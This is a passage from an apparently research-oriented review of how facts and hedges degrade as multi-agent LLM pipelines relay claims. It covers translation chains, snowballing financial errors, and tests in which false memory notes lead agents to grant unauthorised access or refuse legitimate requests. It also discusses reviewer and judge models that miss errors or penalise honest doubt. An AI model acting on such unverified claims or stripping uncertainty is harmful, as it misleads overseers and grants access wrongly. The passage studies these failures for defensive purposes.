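Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts survived instead of style. They had small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one news report, a lorry driver paid a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that a bus was fined $50,000. After 50 rounds the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 a small car did. Every version was stated without hedging, so a reader of the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

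French, German and Dutch did much less damage than Thai. With French and a temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept losing them. A stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or change anything also preserved more facts.

A chain can also level off because almost none of the original content is left. In the hardest test, two models took turns translating a text through four other languages and back into English. After ten rounds, only about 5 percent of the statements in the text still agreed with the original, and after 100 rounds about 4 percent did.

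### The first handoffs lose the most

*Lost Before Translation* describes a chain that levelled off with more of its content intact. The researchers wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. Gemini 3.0 Flash then passed the story along for 100 steps, and was instructed at each step to share the important parts with the next agent. Over 100 runs, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details survived.

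The number of remaining details had fallen close to nine after 20 steps and barely changed afterwards. If every step had removed the same share of the remaining details, about 21 would have been left at that point. The instruction probably explains much of this pattern, because once a text contains only the important parts, the next agent has little to cut. Names, places and the cost of the project tended to last, while hedges and supporting evidence disappeared quickly.

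This is thin evidence about hedges, because only two of the 26 details were hedges. One was a warning that the budget was "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is closer to a report of what somebody said. But the loss matters because, in the same paper's tests, human readers rated texts that had been through 100 steps as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered the facts less well. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader brought back almost none of the missing details.

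In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) followed unsupported claims through shorter chains of five agents. They chose claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that its Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. They used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some chains used the same model for all five agents, and another used a different model for each. An automatic classifier compared every output with the original claim. The table shows how often it judged the two equivalent when agents passed on only text.

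| Stage | Same model throughout (average of five models) | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7% | 93.5% (Qwen3 8B) |
| 2 | 68.9% | 90.3% (Gemma 3 4B) |
| 3 | 65.8% | 79.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| 4 | 64.0% | 41.6% (Mistral 7B) |
| 5 | 62.7% | 31.3% (Granite 3.3 8B) |

In the single-model chains, the first agent changed a quarter of the claims, while the fifth lowered the share still intact by little more than one percentage point. At the end, 62.7 percent of the claims were intact, compared with the 23 percent that would have been left if every agent had preserved 74.7 percent of the intact claims it received. One likely reason is that when a model rewrites its own text, the wording is already close to what it would produce. Claims that survive the first rewrite may also be the easiest to repeat.

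The claims entered the chain as flat statements, with no "may" or "reportedly" to remove, so these percentages don't measure lost hedges. The prompt also asked each agent for a "concise verified summary", although none of the agents could verify anything. An agent might reasonably take this as an invitation to correct the claim, and by the end 11 percent of the outputs in the single-model chains and 21 percent in the mixed chain contradicted the original.

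The experiment does measure semantic drift and invented detail. In the mixed chain, unsupported additions rose from an average of 6 percent of an output after the first agent to 59 percent after the fifth. In the supplier example, an agent might add that the firm stopped making the part "because of falling demand". The next agent can't tell this addition from the original report, so it may pass on both with equal confidence. Much less changed when Cao and Dou sent a record of each claim's source and status along with the text.

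### Weak links in mixed chains

More than half of the mixed chain's total loss occurred at Mistral, the fourth model. The models always ran in the same order, so this result doesn't establish that mixing models is dangerous. Mistral may relay text poorly in any position, or it may have handled Llama's output poorly.

The first-stage results favour the weak-link explanation. Qwen preserved 93.5 percent of the claims at that stage, while the five models averaged 74.7 percent at the first stage of their own chains. If Qwen did equally well in its own chain, the other four averaged only about 70 percent. The models therefore differed widely before any of them received another model's output.

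Mohamed and colleagues also mixed models, choosing Llama or Mistral at random for each translation. With French, the mixed chain lost more than either model did alone. With Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, as we would expect if Llama was just doing some of the translating. Mixing models doesn't always add to the damage, so a developer could learn more by measuring what each model does at its place in the pipeline.

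### Careful copying preserves errors too

Long chains can lose little information if agents only have to copy it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave agents a brief containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due, and each agent had to pass on the complete brief. After six handoffs, a strong model had kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in each of five formats. It kept all of them in ordinary prose when the prompt told it to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. When the strong model had to analyse the brief before passing it on, its messages were longer, but the number of facts that survived hardly changed.

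Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, kept only 61 to 82 percent of the facts. Its results show that the best format depends on the length of the chain. With precise instructions and ordinary prose, it kept 96 percent of the facts at the first handoff and 82 percent after the sixth. With JSON, a format made of labelled fields, it kept 80 percent at the first handoff and 75 percent after the sixth. If each format had continued to lose facts at its earlier rate, JSON would have been ahead by the tenth handoff.

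Zeng mentions an experiment by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. Zeng suggests that such collapses happen when agents have to transform what they receive. A pipeline whose agents summarise, calculate and draw conclusions is more like Ao's chain than Zeng's.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) gives another reason to be careful about generalising from these tests. It audits 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, and lists the decay of messages in telephone games among the effects that vanish or reverse under stricter experimental designs. One of its objections is that the agents merely paraphrase a message, whereas people absorb it and later express it in their own way. This is a serious objection to using such chains as models of human rumour, but it matters less for pipelines of AI agents, many of which do just paraphrase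 what they receive.

The audit found that recent models could identify the purpose of a simulation from its instructions in 65.2 percent of cases. A model that recognises a telephone-game experiment might copy more carefully than it would in a real pipeline.

Accurate copying preserves false claims as well as true ones. In chains of the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. The other facts showed no detectable damage. As Zeng points out, nothing else in the brief indicated the right name, so no agent could have corrected it. The same would apply to a missing hedge. If the first summariser turns "may have stopped" into "stopped", later agents that copy accurately will pass on "stopped".

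Zeng's score also counts facts and not hedges, and a rewrite can keep a fact while dropping its hedge. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite radiology reports several times, a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed high at every turn, even though the certainty of the text changed. A developer who monitors only similarity could therefore miss a gradual loss of doubt. The radiology texts contained 4.84 words of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, and Belem and colleagues suggest that this leaves more uncertainty for repeated paraphrasing to weaken.

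### Later agents can correct a claim

In some chains, later agents improve on earlier ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models take turns answering questions about ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. They split the answers into claims and used reference facts and another model's judgement to score how poorly each claim was supported, with 0 meaning fully supported. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

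But factual accuracy, scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A comparison of successive answers helps explain how both scores could fall. Agents corrected 35 percent of the claims, made 19 percent less risky, made 7 percent worse, and deleted 11 percent. In another 4 percent, they damaged or needlessly removed something that had been right. Deleting a claim can improve the hallucination score whether the claim was false or merely hard to match to a reference fact.

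Part of the apparent improvement comes from the order of the models. The first agents' average score equals GPT-5.3's overall average, and the third agents' average equals Llama 3 70B's. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama last, so the main comparison can't separate the benefit of a later position from the difference between the models.

Jamshidi and colleagues also ran three-agent chains in all six possible orders. The final score, where lower is better, ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 still did better in last place than in first, where it scored roughly 0.42, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped it.

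This kind of correction requires knowledge of the subject. Photosynthesis appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can recognise a mistake in another model's explanation of it. Training gives it no such knowledge of whether a particular supplier closed a production line last week. Even on the familiar topics, answers written using retrieved documents were more accurate, at 0.815, than the three-agent chain's.

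### From a wrong figure to a finished report

An error can also become harder to recognise as agents build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with an invented figure for Boeing's costs, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses it to calculate a rise of 8.3 percent. A writer agent then describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames disrupted supply chains. A reviewer agent approves the report as well reasoned because the report is consistent and the reviewer has no source to check it against.

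To measure the effect, Singh and Pawar built a pipeline of these agents with GPT-4o mini. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings for 140 financial questions. Before the analyst saw the figures, a program changed 346 of them, shifting most amounts by 15 to 40 percent. After every stage, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without giving it any sources, and separately looked for the errors with a program that had the correct figures. The table shows the percentage of the 346 errors that each method found.

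| Text | GPT-4o | Program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop in detection came when the analyst turned figures into calculations, and the reviewer made little difference. By the end, neither method found 82 of the errors, or 23.7 percent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline made the errors invisible, since every one was detectable at the start. However, their table shows 97.7 percent detected at the first stage, so a few were missed there, although each error was detected at one or more of the four stages.

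It is less clear how many of the 82 errors could still have misled a reader. In a version of the pipeline that ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, 92 percent of the wrong figures were still present after the analyst's stage, but only 66 percent after the writer's and 61 percent at the end. The writer seems to have left many of them out of the report. If this also happened with GPT-4o mini, some of the undetected errors were no longer in the report. But a conclusion can stay in the report after the figure behind it is gone. If "Boeing faced rising costs" remains without "$71.2 billion", no check on numbers will find the problem.

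A better detector helps only up to a point. Singh and Pawar tested four more models on the researcher's figures, where errors are easiest to find. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4 percent of the errors, and Qwen3.5 397B, the best, caught 87.0 percent. All four were good at spotting wrong percentages, which often looked absurd, but were worse at spotting wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model has no way to tell that an amount is false if it would be normal for a company of that size.

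This is a case of confidence laundering if somebody takes the reviewer's approval as a sign that the figures are right, even though the wrong figures never had a hedge for an agent to remove. The reviewer had checked only that the report was consistent, and a report built on one false number can easily be consistent.

### Why escape rates can't simply be multiplied

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for how many errors survive a chain. It uses data from the Gemini pipeline, with an automatic check after each of the first three agents. The checks found 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the 346 errors, so 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent escaped. Multiplying the escape rates gives a predicted survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6 percent.

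The 23.7 percent figure does not test this prediction. It comes from the GPT-4o mini pipeline, which had no checks between agents, and it counts errors that neither detection method found in the final text. In the Gemini pipeline with checks, 16.2 percent of the wrong figures were still in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between 10.6 and 16.2 percent to checks that failed to match a number after an agent rounded or reformatted it.

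A more basic problem is that multiplying the checks' miss rates works only if an error that escapes one check has the usual chance of being caught by the next. The first check found 261 errors and missed 85. If the later checks had worked independently, they would have caught about 48 of those 85. They caught only five, bringing the total to 266. An error that the first check misses because of its format will usually get past the same check again. As a result, 23 percent of the errors escaped all three checks, more than twice the predicted share.

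The escape rate of 89.3 percent at the third check is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all 346 errors and only about 85 were still in the text by then. The third check found 37, which may be over 40 percent of those it could have found. Singh and Pawar take the rate to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. But in the GPT-4o mini pipeline, the program with the correct figures still found two-thirds of the errors in the finished report.

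The same caution applies to the summariser that keeps a hedge four times out of five. If it drops hearsay hedges such as "reportedly" but keeps modal ones such as "probably", a chain of five copies will lose the hearsay hedges at the first handoff and may still have the modal ones at the end. To find out how much doubt a long pipeline loses, a developer has to follow the same claims through the whole pipeline, because loss rates measured separately at each handoff don't show whether the losses fall on the same kinds of claim.

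## How receiving agents respond to hedges, sources and warnings

A lost hedge does harm only if the next agent would have acted differently if it had seen the hedge. If a planner orders a replacement part whether it reads "may have stopped" or "has stopped", careful wording earlier in the chain makes no difference. Researchers have tested how much wording matters by giving agents differently worded versions of the same claim and comparing what they do.

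### One false claim in seven wordings

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon had five models control access to resources that each required one of four clearance levels, from lowest to highest: viewer, editor, admin or owner. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if unable to reliably determine the user's clearance. Alice, the fictional employee from Kwon's memory tests, was only a viewer, but a note in the agent's prompt described her as an admin. Kwon worded this note in seven ways and tried each wording on 72 requests per model. The table shows the percentage of requests that the agents wrongly granted.

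| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
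| Hedged and attributed ("a user thinks") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81 percent ceiling depends on the mix of requests, because agents that accepted the claim granted everything an admin may use and refused only what was reserved for an owner. Every model reached this ceiling when it read a flat assertion, which is how memory products often record casual remarks. Most hedges sharply reduced the wrong grants, although GPT-4o mini still granted 40 percent of requests based on a rumour.

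Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident the wording is and not to its source. A ceiling effect weakens part of this conclusion. A bare assertion already led to as many wrong grants as the claim could justify, so naming an official system couldn't have added any, even if the models trust official systems more. The test does show that the agents acted on the claim without needing a source, and that most were no more careful when the source was only "a user".

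### Budgets, and a claim that made agents refuse

Kwon repeated the test with an agent that approved expenses after reading a note that overstated the remaining budget. Each of the five models wrongly approved 38 percent of the expenses, again the maximum possible, whether the note gave no source for the figure or attributed it to a user or a supposed official record. Adding a warning that the figure had never been reconciled with the accounts cut the rate to between 0 and 5 percent.

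"Probably" was much less effective here than in the access test. It reduced wrong approvals to 5 percent for Haiku, but only to 33 percent for Sonnet and 30 percent for Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. The weaker effect may be partly reasonable, because the note gave the budget as "probably around" a certain amount, and an approximate budget is still a useful guide to whether a small expense fits.

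To check whether the agents were simply inclined to approve requests, Kwon reversed the access test with three of the models. Alice was now really an admin, but the note described her as a viewer. When the note stated this flatly, all three models refused every legitimate request. When it said she was "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama escalated the requests, while GPT-4o mini still refused them all. A confident false record can therefore prevent useful actions as well as cause harmful ones. In the supplier example, a record that the part is still in production could keep the planner from ordering a replacement in time.

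### Which hedges agents heed

Kwon also compared the three kinds of hedge in the access test, with three phrases for each kind and three more models. The table shows the average percentage of requests wrongly granted.

| Model | Modal ("probably", "may", "might") | Explicit non-verification ("unverified", "not confirmed", "never checked") | Hearsay ("rumor has it", "someone said", "reportedly") |
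|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 8 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 27 | 54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 39 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 22 | 36 |

Modal hedges worked best and hearsay hedges worst. The stronger models heeded modal hedges completely, and Kwon attributes this to capability because it held for both OpenAI and Anthropic models. Capability explains the hearsay results less well. GPT-5.4 nearly always noticed hearsay, but Sonnet did worse than the smaller Haiku.

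The averages hide large differences between phrases. In the first test, "probably" alone had led GPT-4o mini to grant 40 percent of requests. If it did so again, "may" and "might" must have led to almost no wrong grants, since the three phrases averaged 13 percent. That distinction is sensible, because "probably" expresses more confidence than "might". Among the hearsay phrases, "reportedly" caused most of the wrong grants, including all of Haiku's. Four of the five original models granted 81 percent of requests after reading it, the same share as after a flat assertion, and Llama granted 68 percent.

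Kwon also tested nine hearsay phrases on Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama and found no consistent ranking. All three models treated "sources say" as fact. With "I heard", Sonnet made no wrong grants, while Llama made as many as it did with a flat assertion. A developer therefore can't assume that a hedge that works on one model will work on another. The ranking of the three kinds also depends on the task, since in the budget test a rumour made four of the five models more careful than "probably" did.

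Readers may take "reportedly" as a sign that a claim is true because journalists mostly use it for claims that turn out to be true. Models trained on news stories may have learned to do the same. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how such wording changes models' probability estimates, mentions related research by Ross and Pavlick. They tested 137 verbs in 2019 and found that people and BERT, an early language model, both tend to read what follows these verbs as true.

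A test using facts that models already know gave similar results. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) presented false statements such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 styles to 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted only facts that the model got right when nobody contradicted it. "Might" and "my brother believes" were among the least persuasive styles, while commands such as "remember that" and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive. "I've heard that" was in neither group.

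### Ignoring a hedge and acting in spite of it

An agent that grants access may have overlooked the word "reportedly", or noticed it and thought the evidence good enough. To tell which, Kwon examined the reasons three models gave for granting requests on the claim that Alice was "reportedly an admin". GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt in 19 grants. In one explanation, the agent repeated that Alice was "reportedly an admin" and concluded that her clearance was sufficient.

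When Sonnet granted a request, it mentioned the problem in 18 of 19 cases. In one, it wrote that the clearance was "based on carried memory rather than a verified, authoritative source". Granting the request counts as confidence laundering if Sonnet would have acted the same way on a verified record, even though its explanation contains the doubt.

A reviewer monitoring these agents could use Sonnet's explanations to find and stop doubtful decisions, but GPT-4o mini's explanations don't show which decisions are doubtful. This evidence is limited because Kwon identified mentions of doubt by searching for keywords, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision. Sonnet's complaint was also about memory in general, so it might have written the same thing after reading an unhedged claim.

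### When the source makes a difference

Experiments that give a claim's source more room to affect a model's answer have found that it does. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

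Even so, a model may not weigh sources well. One comparison also included questions the models had got wrong, with the correct answer as the suggestion. In it, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and 27 percent of those from a trustworthy source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 seems to resist bad advice, but it also tended to reject good advice. Prompts that discouraged agreement with the user also made models less responsive to reliable sources, so a developer who trains an agent to resist weak claims should check that it still accepts strong ones.

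Agents also respond differently to different kinds of information about a source. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of agents that read one another's arguments, a stated track record influenced every model more than a title such as "professor" did. Titles still have some effect on small models. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the answers of six simulated colleagues. When the colleagues disagreed, the models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers if no colleague had a title, and 20.6 percent if one had a title such as "team leader".

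The models in Shapira's experiment had some information about each question already, so they had their own answer to compare with a weak claim. Kwon's agents had no information about Alice except the note. A planner that reads about a supplier's production line also has only the text it receives, so the source will probably affect it less than it affected Shapira's models.

### Why an "unverified" tag does so little

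A developer could tag a record as unverified without changing its wording. Kwon tested this in a longer access task. Without the tag, agents wrongly granted 77 percent of requests. The tag cut this to 18 percent for Sonnet and 33 percent for Haiku, but only to 71 percent for Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Both of those models had granted no requests in the seven-wordings test when the note itself described Alice's clearance as recorded but never verified.

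Kwon attributes this difference to where the doubt appears. In "Alice's clearance is admin" followed by a tag, the main sentence is still a confident statement, so the agent can use it and ignore the tag. In "Alice is recorded as admin; this was never checked", the agent reads only that somebody made a record, so it has no confident statement about Alice's clearance to act on.

The explanation is plausible, but some of Kwon's own results don't fit it. In the comparison of hedges, Sonnet granted no requests based on "Alice is an admin, though this is unverified", which is a flat assertion followed by a warning. Yet it wrongly granted 52 percent of requests when an "unverified" tag accompanied a record written by mem0. Those records often included a date and sounded official, which may have mattered more than the position of the warning.

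Kwon also attached the tag to the user's original chatty message about Alice's promotion, instead of mem0's version. Wrong grants then fell to between 0 and 6 percent for four of the models, but were still 72 percent for Qwen. Without the tag, the original message made only Sonnet cautious. The message contained no "maybe" or "reportedly", but it was obviously written by a user. The tag and the visible source seem to have worked together when neither was enough alone, which is another reason to think that the source can matter.

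A tag can cause needless escalation when the record is right. With a correct record of Alice's clearance, Haiku escalated 74 percent of requests because of the tag, Sonnet 42 percent and Qwen none. Some of this caution is justified, since an agent can't know that an unverified record happens to be correct. But the tag was a poor way to obtain it, because its effect varied so much between models. An explicit instruction to distrust the record changes behaviour more reliably but causes even more needless escalation.

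Tags help least when an agent only has to calculate. In another of Kwon's tasks, agents added new amounts to a wrong subtotal, and all five later totals were wrong with or without the tag. A total doesn't include the warning, so unless the agent repeats it next to each new total, the next agent receives a precise figure with no sign of doubt.

### Graders that penalise doubt

Agents can also give a hedge too much weight. Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer it was given, so phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" should have made no difference.

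GPT-4o accepted 92.7 percent of correct answers written by GPT-4, but only 73.7 percent after researchers added expressions of uncertainty to them. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0 to 47.8 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Human judges in a smaller test were almost equally accurate with and without the hedges. Hedging also reversed a comparison between two models. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6 percent of the time, but only 22.8 percent after the researchers hedged them.

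These judges are old, and newer ones may do better. If they don't, a pipeline that generates several reports and keeps the one a judge prefers will tend to discard reports that express honest doubt, even if no agent deletes a hedge. Training a model on such a judge's grades would reward it for leaving that doubt out.

### How much a model's hedges reveal

One objection to this concern about hedges is that a receiving agent loses little by ignoring a model's hedges if they are unrelated to whether its answers are right.

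Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in a version that left out an essential detail. The researchers did not ask the models how sure they were, so any hedging was unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged answers. The models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones.

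Hedges appeared on 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones, so a receiver that saw a hedge should have multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.2. The absence of a hedge should have reduced the odds of an error by only about 15 percent, because 75.3 percent of wrong answers and 88.9 percent of right ones had none. Overall, hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56).

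A model's hedges can be more informative when they vary in strength. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models combine their own knowledge with documents, grouped answers from a Qwen model and a Llama model by the wording of the models' statements about their knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
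| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

A receiver would benefit from paying attention to these differences, but it usually couldn't do so with Qwen, which used none of these phrases in 67 percent of its answers.

The meaning of a hedge also varies from task to task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the hedges of 13 models with how consistently each model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. GPT-5's usual confidence when it used a phrase in one set of questions predicted its confidence when it used that phrase in other sets, with an average error of 11 percentage points for similar questions and 26 points for different kinds of questions. A planner that has learned what a search agent means by "likely" in reports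 about prices may therefore misread the word in reports about factory closures.

### Stated percentages

Asking for a percentage doesn't reliably solve the problem, even with strong models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or more, so the number was little help in telling good answers from bad ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the study's straightforward questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be far larger on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues gave 100 open conjectures in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. It estimated its chance of success at 61.7 percent on average and succeeded on 10.3 percent.

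Other results are more encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two models' probabilities were more accurate than a human tester's, and that Claude Opus 4.6, the best calibrated, clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Training can help too. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), researchers trained agents to pass on calibrated confidence scores. Hiding the scores or replacing them with random numbers made the next agent's own confidence less accurate. When the scores were hidden, the next agent could still judge the content, and its answers stayed as accurate, so the scores helped it more in judging its own reliability than in finding the answer.

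### When ignoring a hedge is costly

As the objection says, a receiver loses little by ignoring an uninformative hedge, but that doesn't justify treating the claim as fact. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, about 44 percent of all answers were wrong. A receiver that knew this and ignored every hedge would underestimate a hedged answer's risk of error by 20 percentage points, while one that took unhedged answers as fact would underestimate their risk of error by 40 points.

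Even an informative hedge should change a decision only in some cases, depending on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose acting on a wrong answer is twice as bad as having to check it. The receiver should then act only if the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. At the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, it should act on an unhedged answer, which has a 60 percent chance of being right, and check a hedged one, which has a 36 percent chance. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a check, as it might be when granting access to sensitive files, the receiver needs 95 percent confidence and should check both.

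The objection also applies mainly to hedges about a model's own confidence. "Probably" is useful only if the model that wrote it can judge its own reliability. Phrases such as "one trade report suggests" and "nobody has called the supplier" describe the evidence, so they are useful whenever they are true, even if the model is badly calibrated. In the access test, most of Kwon's agents heeded "probably" but acted on claims marked "reportedly" as if they were fact, so they disregarded the kind of hedge that depends least on how well a model can judge itself.

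## Whether a tool's output counts as evidence

An agent can also become too sure of a claim because of how it received the claim. Suppose the planner in the supplier example doubts whether the part is still in production and calls a tool named "supply expert", which is another language model prompted to act as an expert. The tool replies, "The supplier has stopped making the part." This reply is a guess, but the planner's software records it as a tool result, in the same form as a figure from the warehouse database.

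In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) call this semantic laundering, where a weakly supported claim is treated as better supported because it crossed an interface that the system trusts. In their main example, a tool named "risk_assessor" passes a task to a language model, and the software logs the model's reply, "High risk", as an observation. In another, a model's tentative diagnosis of pneumonia, with a confidence of 0.65, becomes an observation that the system may state as fact. Unlike Shi and colleagues, who blame formats that leave out doubt, Romanchuk and Bondar blame software that adds trust. Their paper is a theoretical argument and contains no experiments.

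*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem, the loss of security labels when a model paraphrases text. If a model rewrites a note about the confidential "Project Titan" as "Improved login security", a filter that looks for the project's name will miss it.

### What raises a claim's standing

Romanchuk and Bondar write the warrant of a claim P as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩,

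where O is the observations behind P and I is the inference rules that lead from them to P. A step in a pipeline is "epistemically relevant" only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. A validated rule is one whose correctness somebody has established independently, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

Phoning the supplier adds an observation, and calculating how long the stock will last applies a rule of arithmetic, so both are relevant. On this account, asking a language model for an expert opinion is not relevant, even if its output is well argued.

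Semantic laundering occurs when a claim enters a tool or other interface with weak warrant and comes out with strong warrant, although no relevant step occurred in between. Read literally, this is impossible, because under the paper's definitions warrant can't increase without one. The definition makes sense if "strong" describes the status the software records. In that case, the claim's warrant stays the same and the record overstates it.

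### The self-licensing theorem

The paper's central result is a theorem that claims in ordinary agent software inevitably end up helping to justify themselves. It has three assumptions:

1. The software treats the agent's statements and the tools' replies as one interchangeable type of statement.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, which determines whether the agent may assert it, must state it conditionally or must decline to answer. Statements generated by language models can influence this status.

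The proof follows one claim through a tool call. The agent generates p₁, "The supplier has stopped making the part", and sends it to an expert tool, whose language model replies with p₂, "Yes, it has." Under the second assumption, p₂ counts as an observation, and under the third, it helps determine the status of p₁. But p₂ is the same type of statement as p₁ and comes from the same kind of process, so Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the justification is circular. They add that a better expert model wouldn't help, and that having one model judge another's work is unsound for the same reason.

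The proof shows that this software allows such a case, not that the case is inevitable. An agent whose only tools are a thermometer and a stock database could run on the same software for years without a model endorsing its claims. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the second assumption causes trouble only when some tools generate statements.

That assumption is also a doubtful description of what models do. ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, calls every tool result an "observation", but a model can treat an observation as false. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, suggests that Claude might trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It asks Claude to use the same judgement with replies from other copies of Claude working as subagents.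 It doesn't show how well Claude does this.

The third assumption doesn't clearly fit Romanchuk and Bondar's longest code example, because the program never assigns a status to a claim. It adds the tool's reply to the conversation, and the agent then writes a recommendation. Whether the recommendation overstates the evidence depends on the model.

Models differ greatly in how readily they accept weakly sourced claims. In the test by Jiao and colleagues, seven of twelve models accepted as established 29 to 96 percent of claims that came from a single weak source. The other five, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 0 to 5 percent of these claims, but 79 to 100 percent of similar claims that had independent primary records. This is evidence that better models can help, although the test used web pages and not expert tools. Two of the five, Claude Haiku and Sonnet, were relying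 on how the weak source was worded. They called most of the claims established when every page had the same neutral style and only the citations revealed the shared source.

### Influence and circularity

The theorem's most serious weakness is that it treats influence as circularity. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, calls reasoning circular when at least one premise presupposes the conclusion. A standard example is a driver who tests a fuel gauge by reading it repeatedly. Each time, the driver believes the tank is as full as the gauge indicates and concludes that the gauge was right. The readings don't show that the gauge is accurate, because the driver assumed it was from the start. Measuring the fuel with a dipstick would be an independent check.

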